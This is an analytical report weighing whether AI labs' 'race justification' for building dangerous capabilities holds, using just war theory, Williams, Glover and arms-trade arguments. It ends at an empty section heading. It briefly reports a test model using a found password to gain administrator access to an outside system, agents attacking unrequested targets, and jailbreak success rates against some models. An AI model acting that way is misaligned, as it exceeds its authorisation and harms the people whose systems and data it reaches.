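# Can building dangerous capabilities be justified to keep worse actors from getting them first?

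## The question and the ideas needed to judge it

Several of the companies that train the most capable AI systems say that AI could cause a catastrophe. They build it anyway, arguing that if they don't, others will, with less care or worse aims. This report uses the term "race justification" for the claim that an actor is justified in building a dangerous capability because a worse actor would otherwise get it first.

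Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, offers the clearest case. On October 26, 2026, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American law requires before a firm sells shares to the public. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company's warning that advanced AI systems could “pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity”, especially if people misuse them, turn them into weapons or let them run with great autonomy. The company added that this concern exists “within our organization” (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*) and that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the damage.

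Nine months earlier the company had published its reason for going ahead. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, calls the strategy a "calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have labs that care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to "developers less focused on safety". Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, found versions of the same statement all over the company's website.

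A warning in a share prospectus is weak evidence of what a company believes, since lawyers list every risk they can think of, but Anthropic's staff say the same thing elsewhere. In City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems do what people intend, puts the risk that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent, though he calls the risk from current models low. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer who follows the industry, concludes that the company played down the danger for investors. Mowshowitz also infers from the filing that Anthropic will slow its progress only along with the rest of the industry.

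OpenAI is in a similar position. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies hope more powerful models will work out how to make later models safe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shares that hope, but he calls a race toward self-improving AI risky and supports both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules.

Many people find it absurd to build a dangerous capability to keep worse actors from getting it first. The *Current Affairs* article "If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist" makes this objection in its title. The objection is incomplete, because one company's refusal does not prevent the product from existing if others go on to make it. But saying that others will make it is not enough to justify building it. People have used the same argument to defend arms sales and bribery, and it plainly does not excuse everything.

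### The terms

A dangerous capability is an ability of an AI system that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or loss of control. In a filing to investors, Anthropic reported misuse by attackers who had already used AI to find software vulnerabilities and write malware, and it raised the prospect of chemical weapons. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes a small accident from the same filing. A Claude model being tested on its hacking skills used a password it had found to gain administrator access to a real outside system, changed settings there and reached someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was pursuing anything beyond its assigned task. Loss of control would be worse, because the system would act on aims its makers never intended and they could no longer stop or correct it.

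A capability can be dangerous even when it is built for protection. A model that can find flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for attackers. A lab that wants the protective use has to build the harmful one too, which is a large part of why it is hard to judge whether racing to get a capability before worse actors is justified.

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, while many other firms build products on top of them. Staying in that group takes constant effort. Mills reported that Anthropic acknowledged that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures.

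The worse actor is anyone who, according to the argument's proponents, must not get the capability first. This may be a careless rival, an authoritarian government or a malicious user, and the distinction matters because building first affects each differently. A lab that sets a good example might shame a careless competitor into better habits, but it is unlikely to shame an authoritarian government. Malicious users seldom train frontier models themselves. They rent, steal or download them, so they may get one from the careful lab that built first.

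### Justification, excuse and risk

To justify an act is to claim that it was permissible, all things considered, as when an ambulance driver is right to run a red light. To excuse an act is to concede that it was wrong but deny some or all of the blame. For example, a nurse who gives the wrong drug because a supplier mislabeled the bottle has done the wrong thing, but nobody blames her for it.

People who deal with a frontier lab should care whether it is offering a justification or an excuse. If building is justified, an employee may help with it, and a regulator has less reason to step in. If it is only excusable, the executives may deserve some sympathy for the pressure they are under, but the regulator should still stop them, and the excuse doesn't cover an engineer who has other job offers and so isn't under the same pressure.

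*Claude's Constitution* sounds in some places like an excuse and in others like a justification. Askell and colleagues write that a “wiser and more coordinated civilization” would probably develop advanced AI with more caution and less commercial pressure, which could be read as an excuse based on hard circumstances. But in the same passage they accept “full responsibility” for the company's actions regardless, and they present its strategy as a bet that taking part is better than abstaining. That amounts to claiming the company chose rightly, which requires a justification.

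Someone who builds a dangerous capability mostly has to justify imposing a risk, rather than causing a harm. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has harmed nobody, yet most of us think he wronged the people on the road. We don't think this of every risk, since sober driving also endangers people. Whether a driver wrongs the people he endangers depends largely on whether he has a good enough reason and whether they had any say.

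The usual measure of a risk is its expected harm, which is the sum of the harm in each possible outcome multiplied by that outcome's probability. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone alive, some eight billion people, has an expected toll of about 80 million deaths. For comparison, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War*, an entry by the philosopher Seth Lazar, puts the direct casualties of the Second World War at over 60 million. Lazar adopts expected harm as the obvious way to judge an act before anyone knows its results, but adds that it hides problems philosophers have hardly worked on. One is that it treats a 1 percent chance of killing everyone as equal to the certain death of 80 million people, when it is far from clear that the two are equally bad.

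The published percentages also estimate the danger from AI as a whole, whoever builds it. This is true of Hubinger's figure and of the 10 to 25 percent that Nolan attributes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. But the race justification depends on how much this particular lab raises or lowers that danger by building too.

### What just war theory contributes

Just war theory is the tradition of thought about when going to war can be right. It is useful because governments have so often defended wars in the same form, by saying that they had to act before someone worse did, and philosophers have had centuries to find the weak points. It is also not a plain counting of consequences. Hurka (2014), in *Proportionality and Necessity*, explains that on this theory a war with the best overall outcome can still be wrong. Five of its conditions matter for the labs:

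- Just cause: the act averts a wrong of the few kinds grave enough to warrant it, such as aggression or genocide.
- Necessity: no less harmful course would achieve the protective aim as well.
- Likely success: the act has a reasonable chance of achieving that aim.
- Proportionality: the harm or risk imposed is not excessive for the harm or risk averted.
- Legitimate authority: whoever takes the decision has the standing to take it for the people it affects.

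The traditional list has a sixth condition, right intention, which rules out using a good cause as a pretext for a bad one. Founders' motives are fair to question when they stand to become very rich. But outsiders can't see motives, and Lazar doubts that the condition matters much even in war.

Necessity and proportionality are easy to confuse. If a woman is about to murder you, killing her is proportionate, but if you could stop her by knocking her out, killing her is unnecessary and therefore wrong. Judging proportionality means comparing an act with letting the threat run its course, while judging necessity means comparing it with everything else one might do about the threat. To judge proportionality, a frontier lab would compare building dangerous capabilities with standing aside while a rival builds them. To judge necessity, it would have to consider other options, such as pressing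 for binding rules, agreeing with competitors to slow down, or doing safety research on less powerful models.

Philosophers who write about dirty hands ask whether a leader should ever break the deepest moral rules to prevent a disaster, and whether a leader who rightly does so is still guilty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* recounts that Michael Walzer gave the problem its present name and holds that a leader can be right to break these rules and still be guilty. Similarly, a lab that says it has a good reason to endanger people might be right and still owe those people something.

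The debate over preemption is about how near and how definite an attack must be before the likely victim may strike first. Preemption is a response to an attack about to happen, while prevention targets a threat that may arise later. The classic legal standard, the *Caroline* test, allows only preemption. The same question applies to the race justification, which always concerns something a rival has not done yet.

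### Where the comparison with war breaks down

Training a model is easier to justify than a first strike because it attacks nobody, but it is also an unusual form of defense. A successful first strike destroys the enemy's means of attack, while a lab that finishes first leaves its rival's chips, staff and plans intact. The rival isn't attacking anyone either, and may be building for the same stated reason.

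Leaders who start a war know that people will die, whereas the AI catastrophe that labs risk causing may never happen. An act that will probably hurt nobody needs less justification than one that will certainly kill thousands, so this difference helps the labs' case. But the uncertainty about how large the risk is weakens it. A general can use earlier wars to estimate the death toll of the next one. There is no series of past AI catastrophes to use in the same way, so estimates of the probability are judgments, and many come from people with a stake in the answer.

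The most serious of the three gaps, it seems to me, is that the people in danger are mostly not the rival. Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, reports broad agreement that self-defense is justified only if, among other things, there are grounds to prefer the defender's interests to the target's. Usually the grounds are obvious, since the target is the attacker. Many philosophers would say that he is liable, meaning that by his own conduct he has lost the right not to be harmed in that way. But a schoolteacher in Lagos has done nothing to make herself liable to a risk from a model trained in California.

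So the labs cannot use the ordinary argument for self-defense. They need what philosophers call a lesser-evil justification, in which rights are “overridden but not lost” (Lazar 2016, *Notes to War*). The closest case in war is a raid on a weapons factory that will foreseeably kill the people living next door. Even there, the harm to bystanders has to be unintended, necessary and proportionate. Because bystanders keep their rights, the good at stake also has to be much greater than it would need to be to justify harming an attacker.

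The labs can reply that the bystanders are also the people they say they are protecting, which is not true of the factory's neighbors. If a careful lab really lowers the total danger to the teacher, she has reason to be glad of it, even though nobody asked her. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a legal duty to consider more than profit. It states that it must balance its stockholders' interests against those of people “materially affected by our conduct”, but it can weigh the teacher's interests without having her permission.

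### The order of the tests

The first step is to state the labs' argument premise by premise so that it can be tested. The next is to examine replaceability, the claim that if one agent declines to do something, another will do it instead. If that claim is false, the race justification fails. If it is true, the dirty hands problem remains, which is whether avoiding a worse outcome can make a grave wrong right. Just cause then raises a question of principle, how near and definite a threat must be, and a question of fact, whether the rivals are as close and as bad as the labs say. After that come necessity, likely success and proportionality. Authority and accountability come last, because even when a risk to other people's lives is worth taking, whoever takes it must be entitled to do so.

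Each test has three possible findings. “Met” means the evidence supports the condition, given what the labs have said and done. “Not met” means the evidence goes against it. “Undetermined” means the facts that would settle the matter are missing, secret or in dispute, so the finding doesn't establish whether a lab meets the condition. On Lazar's account, harm is bad in itself and whoever causes it needs a positive reason, so the party imposing the risk must supply the missing facts.

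Philosophers disagree about how much failing a single condition matters. On the traditional theory that Hurka describes, a war is wrong if it lacks a just cause or a competent authority. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on war, Lazar argues that only necessity and proportionality are strictly required. On his view, acting without authority is one more wrong to weigh, and a low chance of success matters because pointless harm is so hard to justify. A lab that failed the authority test might therefore still have a case on Lazar's view, but a lab that failed necessity or proportionality would have none on either view.

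## What the labs say, written out as premises

On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, emailed Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that he thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The two men founded OpenAI with several others that December. The email became public years later through Musk's lawsuit against the company.

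The email is a very short version of the race justification. Altman didn't explain why Google would do worse, or how a second lab would make Google any safer. Musk later gave part of an answer. In February 2016 he told a colleague that a win for DeepMind, Google's AI lab, would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He had founded another lab, xAI, by the time he testified in April 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that he said AI "could kill us all" and traced OpenAI's founding to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist", meaning someone who unfairly favors his own species.

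### OpenAI's reasons

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI explained why it would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company argued that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence what AGI did to society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

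The promise follows from the race justification. If a company builds only because someone worse would otherwise get there first, it no longer has a reason to build once someone equally careful is ahead. OpenAI would have judged for itself which rivals were careful enough, so it could easily have found grounds not to step aside. Still, it had named a condition under which it would stop.

Altman restated the company's aims on April 26, 2026, in *Our principles* (2026), and left out the promise. Desmarais (2026) compared the two documents in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* and concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Omitting a promise is weaker than withdrawing it, and Altman does expect periods when OpenAI must work with governments and other labs to solve serious safety problems before going further. But the feared outcome has changed since 2015 to a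 future in which "a small handful of companies" controls superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. An outsider would probably name OpenAI first among the companies likely to be in that handful. Altman's remedy is to put general AI in the hands of as many people as possible.

Altman and Pachocki (2026) added a research reason in *Built for broad benefit*, saying that people will need capable AI systems working alongside them to make enough progress on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. They called the pressures of commercial and national competition "hard to escape" and asked for an international organization that could slow development when necessary.

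In a post on November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The post also calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). But according to the same post, OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Taken literally, this limits the race justification, because OpenAI would not build a system nobody could control even if a worse actor were about to build one.

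### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic also started from research in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), writing that a major reason it exists is the need to do safety research on the most capable models. It argued that some of the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, and that some safety methods work only on large models. If large models turned out to be very dangerous, it wrote, only experiments on large models could prove it. Anthropic admitted that safety research might speed up the release of dangerous technology. It said that it had trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and did not release it until the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

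This reason is narrower than the race justification. It assumes that other people are building large models, but not that they are any worse than Anthropic. It also supports training such models more directly than it supports selling them. In the January 2026 constitution, Askell and colleagues defend selling them by arguing that commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives Anthropic more influence over policy and industry norms.

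In 2023 Anthropic also described when its strategy would be wrong. It said that if making AI safe proved essentially impossible, then "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems", and the company's job would be to gather the evidence and warn others. It added that it should act as though safety might be impossible until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary.

Anthropic's chief executive makes the fullest argument that others will build anyway. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that progress might be slower than he expects and that many of the risks might never materialize, but he was much less tentative about the prospects for stopping. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company doesn't build it, others will do so "nearly as fast". He also argued that if every company in the democracies stopped,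 authoritarian governments would keep going, and nobody could make them stop. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable". He did see room to slow down slightly by denying authoritarian states the chips they need, then using some of the resulting lead to build more carefully.

By September he had changed his mind about the pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improvement, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development and partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He now favors pacing, or deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. He still offers a race justification in the same essay, warning that not building could place AI "in the hands of authoritarian powers". Pacing allows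 development to continue, so the two essays don't flatly contradict each other. But readers can no longer cite the January essay's claim that a substantial slowdown is out of reach as his settled view.

### The national version

Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, applies the argument to countries. The company argues that democracies must lead in AI because the Chinese Communist Party would use a lead to automate repression and strengthen its army. As an example, it cites its own Claude Mythos Preview, a model released to selected partners in April 2026 that can find flaws in software and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the company argues, the Chinese government would have been the first able to use it against American infrastructure.

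The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote it as one example of a view they reject, and they reduce that view to four assumptions:

- AGI is technically feasible soon.
- Whoever controls it while competitors don't gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.
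- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
- Some other actor is already racing or is likely to.

These assumptions concern national self-interest. A government that accepts them could conclude that winning is good for its own citizens. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a moral case for racing also requires that this actor's victory be much better for the world. The labs need the moral case because they say they are acting for humanity. The schoolteacher in Lagos may not care whether America stays ahead, but she has a large stake in whether anyone dominates everyone else.

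In *2028*, Anthropic is wary of the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, whereas the company expects a continuing contest for advantage. That makes the argument more demanding, because getting a capability first then protects people only while the lab or its country stays ahead, and the lab will have the same reason to take each later risk. Amodei's January essay describes something closer to a finish line. He fears that a leader could use AI to build better AI and become very hard to catch.

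Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that most leaders of the big AI companies favor racing, but the calls they cite for democracies to get there first come from Altman and Amodei. From Google DeepMind they cite a forecast by its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, that human-level AI was "probably three to five years away", and a safety plan that relies partly on future AI to help people oversee AI. These concern how soon someone will build human-level AI and what building it might achieve, but neither includes the claim that a worse actor would otherwise build it first.

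### The six premises

Put together, these statements give an argument with six premises:

1. Replaceability: someone else will build the capability soon, whatever this lab does.
2. Worse actor: that someone would do worse with it.
3. Likely success: if this lab builds it, the bad outcome becomes less likely.
4. Necessity: no less dangerous course would do as well.
5. Proportionality: the risk the lab adds is small enough for the risk it removes.
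6. Authority: the lab is entitled to take this decision and will answer for it.

If all six premises are true, the lab may build. In conversation, people usually give only two of them, replaceability and the worse actor ("if we don't, someone worse will"), and these don't support the conclusion by themselves. If a reckless driver will be on the road tonight whatever you do, that is no reason for you to drive too, even if you drive better, unless your being there makes him less dangerous. A lab likewise has to explain what its own building changes.

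The phrase "whatever this lab does" also assumes that a lab's choices don't affect whether its rivals race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show where this assumption comes from with a prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off. In their version, each actor gets 3 points if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, the racer gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Racing then scores higher whatever the other side does, since 4 beats 3 and 2 beats 0, yet two racers end up with 2 points each when they could have had 3. The authors deny that the real situation has this structure, arguing that racing raises the risk of catastrophe even for the winner and that one side's choice affects whether the other races. If they are right about the second point, a lab can't treat its rivals' plans as fixed when making its own.

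The table sorts what Anthropic and OpenAI have said in the documents above. "Argues" means the company gives reasons for the premise, and "asserts" means it states or implies the premise without giving reasons.

| Premise | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceability | Argues: the recipe is simple, the rewards are huge and authoritarian states would not stop | Asserts: Altman in 2015; by 2026, competition is "hard to escape" |
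| Worse actor | Argues about the Chinese government; asserts about less careful labs | Asserts: Google in 2015, "a small handful of companies" in 2026 |
| Likely success | Argues: research on frontier models, a good example to rivals, a lead for democracies | Argues: AI will help with alignment research, and wide access will spread power |
| Necessity | Argues that research on small models is not enough; has changed its view of slowing down | Asserts that advocacy alone is not enough; supports shared limits |
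| Proportionality | Asserts: a "calculated bet" | Leaves unsaid, but would give up superintelligence before human control |
| Authority | Asserts full responsibility; leaves its right to decide unsaid | Asserts a duty to humanity; leaves its right to decide unsaid |

Both companies write much more about the world around them than about the danger they add. Askell and colleagues call the strategy a "calculated bet" in the constitution, but they don't give a calculation. They don't say how much Anthropic thinks its own AI development raises the risk, or how much it lowers it.

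Both chief executives concede that AI companies should not have full authority over AI. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to governments or to companies, and wants a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. He cites the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body designed to hold Anthropic to its mission, as one check on the company's power. Altman wants democratic processes to settle the key decisions about AI, so that labs don't make them alone. Until someone sets up such processes, the labs go on making many of those decisions. Askell and colleagues also grant that "many good, wise, and reasonable humans" disagree with Anthropic's strategy, and those people bear the risk along with everyone else.

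### Three kinds of worse actor

In *2028*, Anthropic discusses careless rivals, an authoritarian government and malicious users within a few paragraphs. But an argument for building first to counter one of them doesn't automatically apply to the others.

The main hope with a careless rival is to lead by example. Amodei calls this a race to the top, in which a careful lab proves that safety and commercial success go together and its competitors raise their standards to keep up. This could work on a rival that wants the same customers and researchers. But Anthropic also warns in *2028* that a neck-and-neck contest pushes labs to release models sooner, with fewer safety checks, and makes governments reluctant to regulate. The company makes this point about American and Chinese labs, but another strong lab in San Francisco also intensifies the competition. So a careful lab's example has to improve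 its rivals' behavior by more than the extra competition worsens it.

The argument has to rely on keeping a lead when the worse actor is an authoritarian government. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most worrying of the actors that might use AI to seize power, followed by democracies that are strong in AI, then other undemocratic countries with large data centers, then AI companies, including his own. He fears that an authoritarian government could use AI to crush dissent at home and dominate other countries. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects to this ranking, arguing that how a state treats its own people doesn't by itself make it a threat to anyone else. The article notes that Amodei himself expects the Chinese people to suffer most.

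The objection doesn't remove the threat of conquest, because Amodei also argues that a country without powerful AI might have no defense against a country that has it. But it does show that conquest and domestic repression are separate harms. An American lead might deter an attack on Taiwan, but it is much harder to see how it would protect a dissident in Xinjiang. Amodei concedes that even under a balance of power, each government could use its own AI to repress its own population.

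Even if democracies must stay ahead of China, it doesn't follow that Anthropic, OpenAI or any other particular lab must build frontier models, because some lab in a democracy only has to be ahead, and several already are. A company could reply that its models widen the lead and help defend democracies, and Anthropic does supply the American government for that reason. But Anthropic also reports that Chinese labs stay close partly through distillation, training their own models on the outputs of American ones. If so, each new American frontier model also gives those labs more to copy. And the remedies Anthropic recommends in *2028*, such as tighter controls on chip exports, would hold China back whether or not Anthropic trained another model.

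The risk from malicious users depends on whether they can get access to a capability once somebody else has built it. Amodei relies on safeguards to prevent this, including filters that block answers about biological weapons. These filters account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. He says that not every company has such filters, and that nothing requires those that do to keep them. A careful lab's filters can't stop someone from using a careless lab's model. Anthropic cites a government test in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. It adds that once a lab publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can remove the safeguards.

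Building first can help against attackers when defenders get the tool early. Anthropic reports that the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Amodei expects less from defense in biology because a pathogen spreads by itself, while detecting it and vaccinating people takes organization and time. Even with a head start, a health service might not be able to prepare for a new disease.

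A measure that works against one of these actors can make another more dangerous. Altman's answer to concentrated power is to give everyone access, which would include malicious users, and he accepts that very capable models may make it easier to create a new pathogen. Keeping a model secret protects it from those users but leaves more power with the company. Speed may help in staying ahead of an authoritarian state, but it also makes labs careless. Amodei concedes that taking time to build safely is in "genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead.

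The alternatives also differ by actor. In January Amodei was skeptical about most international cooperation on AI, but he saw some chance of a worldwide agreement on biological weapons, because dictators don't want bioterrorist attacks either. So even if a lab is right that no treaty will restrain China's military use of AI, a treaty might still help against bioterrorists. Anyone who offers the race justification should therefore say which worse actor they mean and defend all six premises for that actor.

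### Reasons that don't depend on a race

Some of the labs' reasons for building AI would hold even if they had no rivals. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. Askell and colleagues hope that models like Claude could compress decades of scientific progress into a few years and help lift billions of people out of poverty. For this reason, they say that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe.

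OpenAI relies on such reasons even more. Altman attributes its enormous spending on computing power to "our fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity". Altman and Pachocki compare AI to the arrival of electricity in rural America and want to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI. In the November post that Landymore quotes, Altman and Brockman mention treatments for diseases, new businesses, and defense against cyberattacks, and only the last of these concerns a worse actor.

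A lab may have both kinds of reason, but they predict different behavior. If it builds only to keep a worse actor from being first, it should be willing to stop once its rivals have verifiably stopped. If it also builds to cure cancer, it may want to carry on. Curing the sick is a very serious reason, but it doesn't depend on who would otherwise get there first, so the lab then needs a different argument. It has to explain why it is justified in risking the lives of people who never agreed to it in order to bring those benefits sooner.

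Replaceability also weakens the appeal to benefits. Amodei writes that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. But the benefits disappear only if everyone stops, and he argued in January that not everyone will. If other companies would build the same systems nearly as fast, most of the cures those systems produce would arrive nearly as fast too. A lab that relies on replaceability to justify the risk can therefore take credit only for the cures that come sooner, or reach more people, because of its own work.

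## Does it matter that someone else would do it anyway?

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams described a chemist called George, whose position resembles that of an engineer with an offer from a frontier lab. George has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, and his wife supports the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that does research on chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and says he can't accept. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on without him, and the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and would push the research harder. He admits that he wants George to have the post partly because the other man alarms him.

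George is told that if he turns the job down, someone worse will take it. Under utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is whichever produces the most happiness overall, he should take the job. Williams thought this answer was wrong, though he believed a utilitarian would find it obvious.

Williams's explanation starts from what he called negative responsibility. If only outcomes matter, George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does himself, so if he lets the zealous chemist have the post, he must answer for that chemist's work. Williams objected that this ignores the other chemist's own intentions. Most of us think each person is specially responsible for what he himself does. A lab relies on negative responsibility when it says that standing aside would leave AI to someone worse, because it treats the rival's decision as a consequence of its own.

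Williams connected this to integrity. George's opposition to these weapons is a commitment, part of what his life is about. If he has to drop it whenever a less scrupulous person is next in line, other people's projects determine what he does with his life. George feels bad about the job because he thinks the work is wrong, so a utilitarian who adds his distress to the sum and finds it small has missed Williams's point.

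The argument supports George's refusal because he opposes the weapons. It gives a chemist who never minded them much less reason to refuse. Most founders of AI labs want advanced AI to exist, so building it doesn't betray their deepest commitments. An engineer who believes that nobody should build superintelligence yet, and who is offered a job helping to build it, is much more like George.

Williams did not think that integrity always outweighs consequences. In his other story, a traveler called Jim finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim shoots one himself. Williams supposed that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot, though he denied that this was obvious. The labs would surely rather compare themselves to Jim, since they too speak of preventing many deaths. But Jim knows what will happen if he refuses, while a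 frontier lab can only forecast what its rivals will do. The captives are also begging Jim to accept, whereas most of the people a lab endangers have not asked it to act on their behalf.

### When an act really makes no difference

The British philosopher Jonathan Glover defended judging acts by their consequences in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). His examples were the British arms trade with South Africa and a scientist who takes a job in chemical weapons. He began by noting that the argument "someone else would do it anyway" would also excuse hired killers and police torturers, since someone can always be found to do those jobs. Still, he thought anyone who cares mainly about results would find the argument hard to refute.

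Glover first rejected a weaker claim, that one person's part is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each takes one villager's plate of a hundred beans. They later feel guilty, so on the next raid each bandit takes a single bean from every plate. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit concludes that he has hurt nobody, yet the village goes just as hungry as before. Glover drew from this a principle of divisibility, that when many small acts add up to a harm, each act carries its fraction of the total. An engineer who does a thousandth of the work on a dangerous model therefore can't treat his share of the harm as zero.

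The claim that an act makes no difference is harder to answer. Glover argued that asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't help, because a full description of the act has to include the fact that someone else is ready to do it, and the question then leads back to the same answer. He also rejected a principle he drew from the Soviet dissident Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, that a person may let the lie come into the world but not through him. Glover thought this put a clean conscience above the people who would suffer for it. He argued against Williams that a person can set aside a moral feeling without losing his integrity. Someone who recoils from animal experiments, for example, may decide after considering their medical benefits that he overreacted.

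He thinks the argument often fails because of the choice's other consequences. The chemist who refuses can look for more useful research. His refusal may lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues, and he can campaign without looking like a hypocrite, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat did after leaving the atomic bomb project. If he takes the job intending to work slowly, he will have to deceive his employer every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life.

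Glover gave special weight to what he called spirals, effects that feed on themselves. When people stop buying a currency, confidence in it falls, so fewer people buy it. AI development could spiral in either direction. Each new lab gives the others a reason to hurry, while a leading company that closed because it feared a catastrophe might make employees and governments elsewhere take that fear more seriously. Glover conceded that nobody can say where a spiral will begin or how fast it will move. Because of that uncertainty, any lab would find it difficult to measure these effects or to claim that its choice would change nothing.

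Glover accepted the argument in cases where all of these effects together don't outweigh it. He added, half joking, that one should sometimes keep quiet about it. The worry behind the joke is that most people judge their own case generously, so an argument that is sound when a few careful people use it does damage when everyone does. The labs have published their own version of the argument, and any rival that thinks itself more responsible can use it too.

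### The same argument in the arms trade

In July 2002 Tony Blair, then Britain's prime minister, defended arms exports by saying that otherwise "someone else supplies the arms that we supply". Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* uses his remark as its example of this kind of argument. After the Hong Kong police used British tear gas on pro-democracy protesters in 2014, Britain's foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, called the gas's origin "a rather immaterial point" because the police could have bought it from the United States. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, the political philosopher James Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument.

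Some critics dispute the claim that refusing makes no difference because someone else will step in. The Trump administration used this argument in 2019, when Congress voted to suspend arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Stimson Center's *If we don't sell it, someone else will* (2023) replies that buyers who lose access to American weapons weigh many things before turning to another supplier, so a quick switch is far from certain. Christensen adds that even where other sellers exist, one more can push prices down and let a brutal regime buy more.

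Christensen also asks what a seller must know beforehand. He imagines an official who approves an arms sale without checking whether it will make a difference. It happens to make none, but Christensen thinks she still acts wrongly. Weapons exist to affect other people, and a buyer seldom picks a supplier who offers no advantage, so she should have presumed the sale would matter until evidence showed otherwise. The same presumption seems fair for a frontier lab, whose customers pay for its models because they are better or cheaper than the alternatives.

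An act can be wrong even if it makes no difference. Christensen cites a variation on Jim's story by the philosopher Victor Tadros, in which the soldier means to kill just one villager and offers Jim some jellybeans to do it for him. The villager dies either way, yet Jim surely may not kill him for sweets. Unlike Jim, arms dealers and AI labs usually foresee deaths without intending them. Christensen suspects that arms sales are still exploitative, because the dealers profit from the victims' exposure to danger. He contrasts them with funeral directors, who profit from easing a loss. A lab that makes money from a race it calls dangerous can claim to be like the funeral director only if it really makes the race less dangerous.

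The British government has also offered a more ambitious defense, closer to the race justification, that arming Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen gave Britain influence, which it used to make the Saudis fight less brutally. Jeremy Hunt, a later foreign secretary, wrote that halting exports would make Britain "irrelevant to the course of events in Yemen". In *The Morality of Substitution Intervention*, Christensen tests this defense by asking what would have happened without British weapons. Another supplier might have gained similar influence, the Saudis might have fought on with nobody to restrain them, or they might have been unable to fight as brutally. He concludes that the policy was unjustified because Britain had not plausibly achieved enough good to offset the harm it did.

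Hunt's defense requires that other countries would sell the weapons if Britain didn't, but wouldn't restrain their use as Britain does. A careful lab likewise has to claim that its rivals would build the dangerous capabilities anyway, but wouldn't replace the good it does. If they would fully replace everything it does, including its safety research and its influence on regulation, then it does neither harm nor good by building.

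### Replacement in numbers

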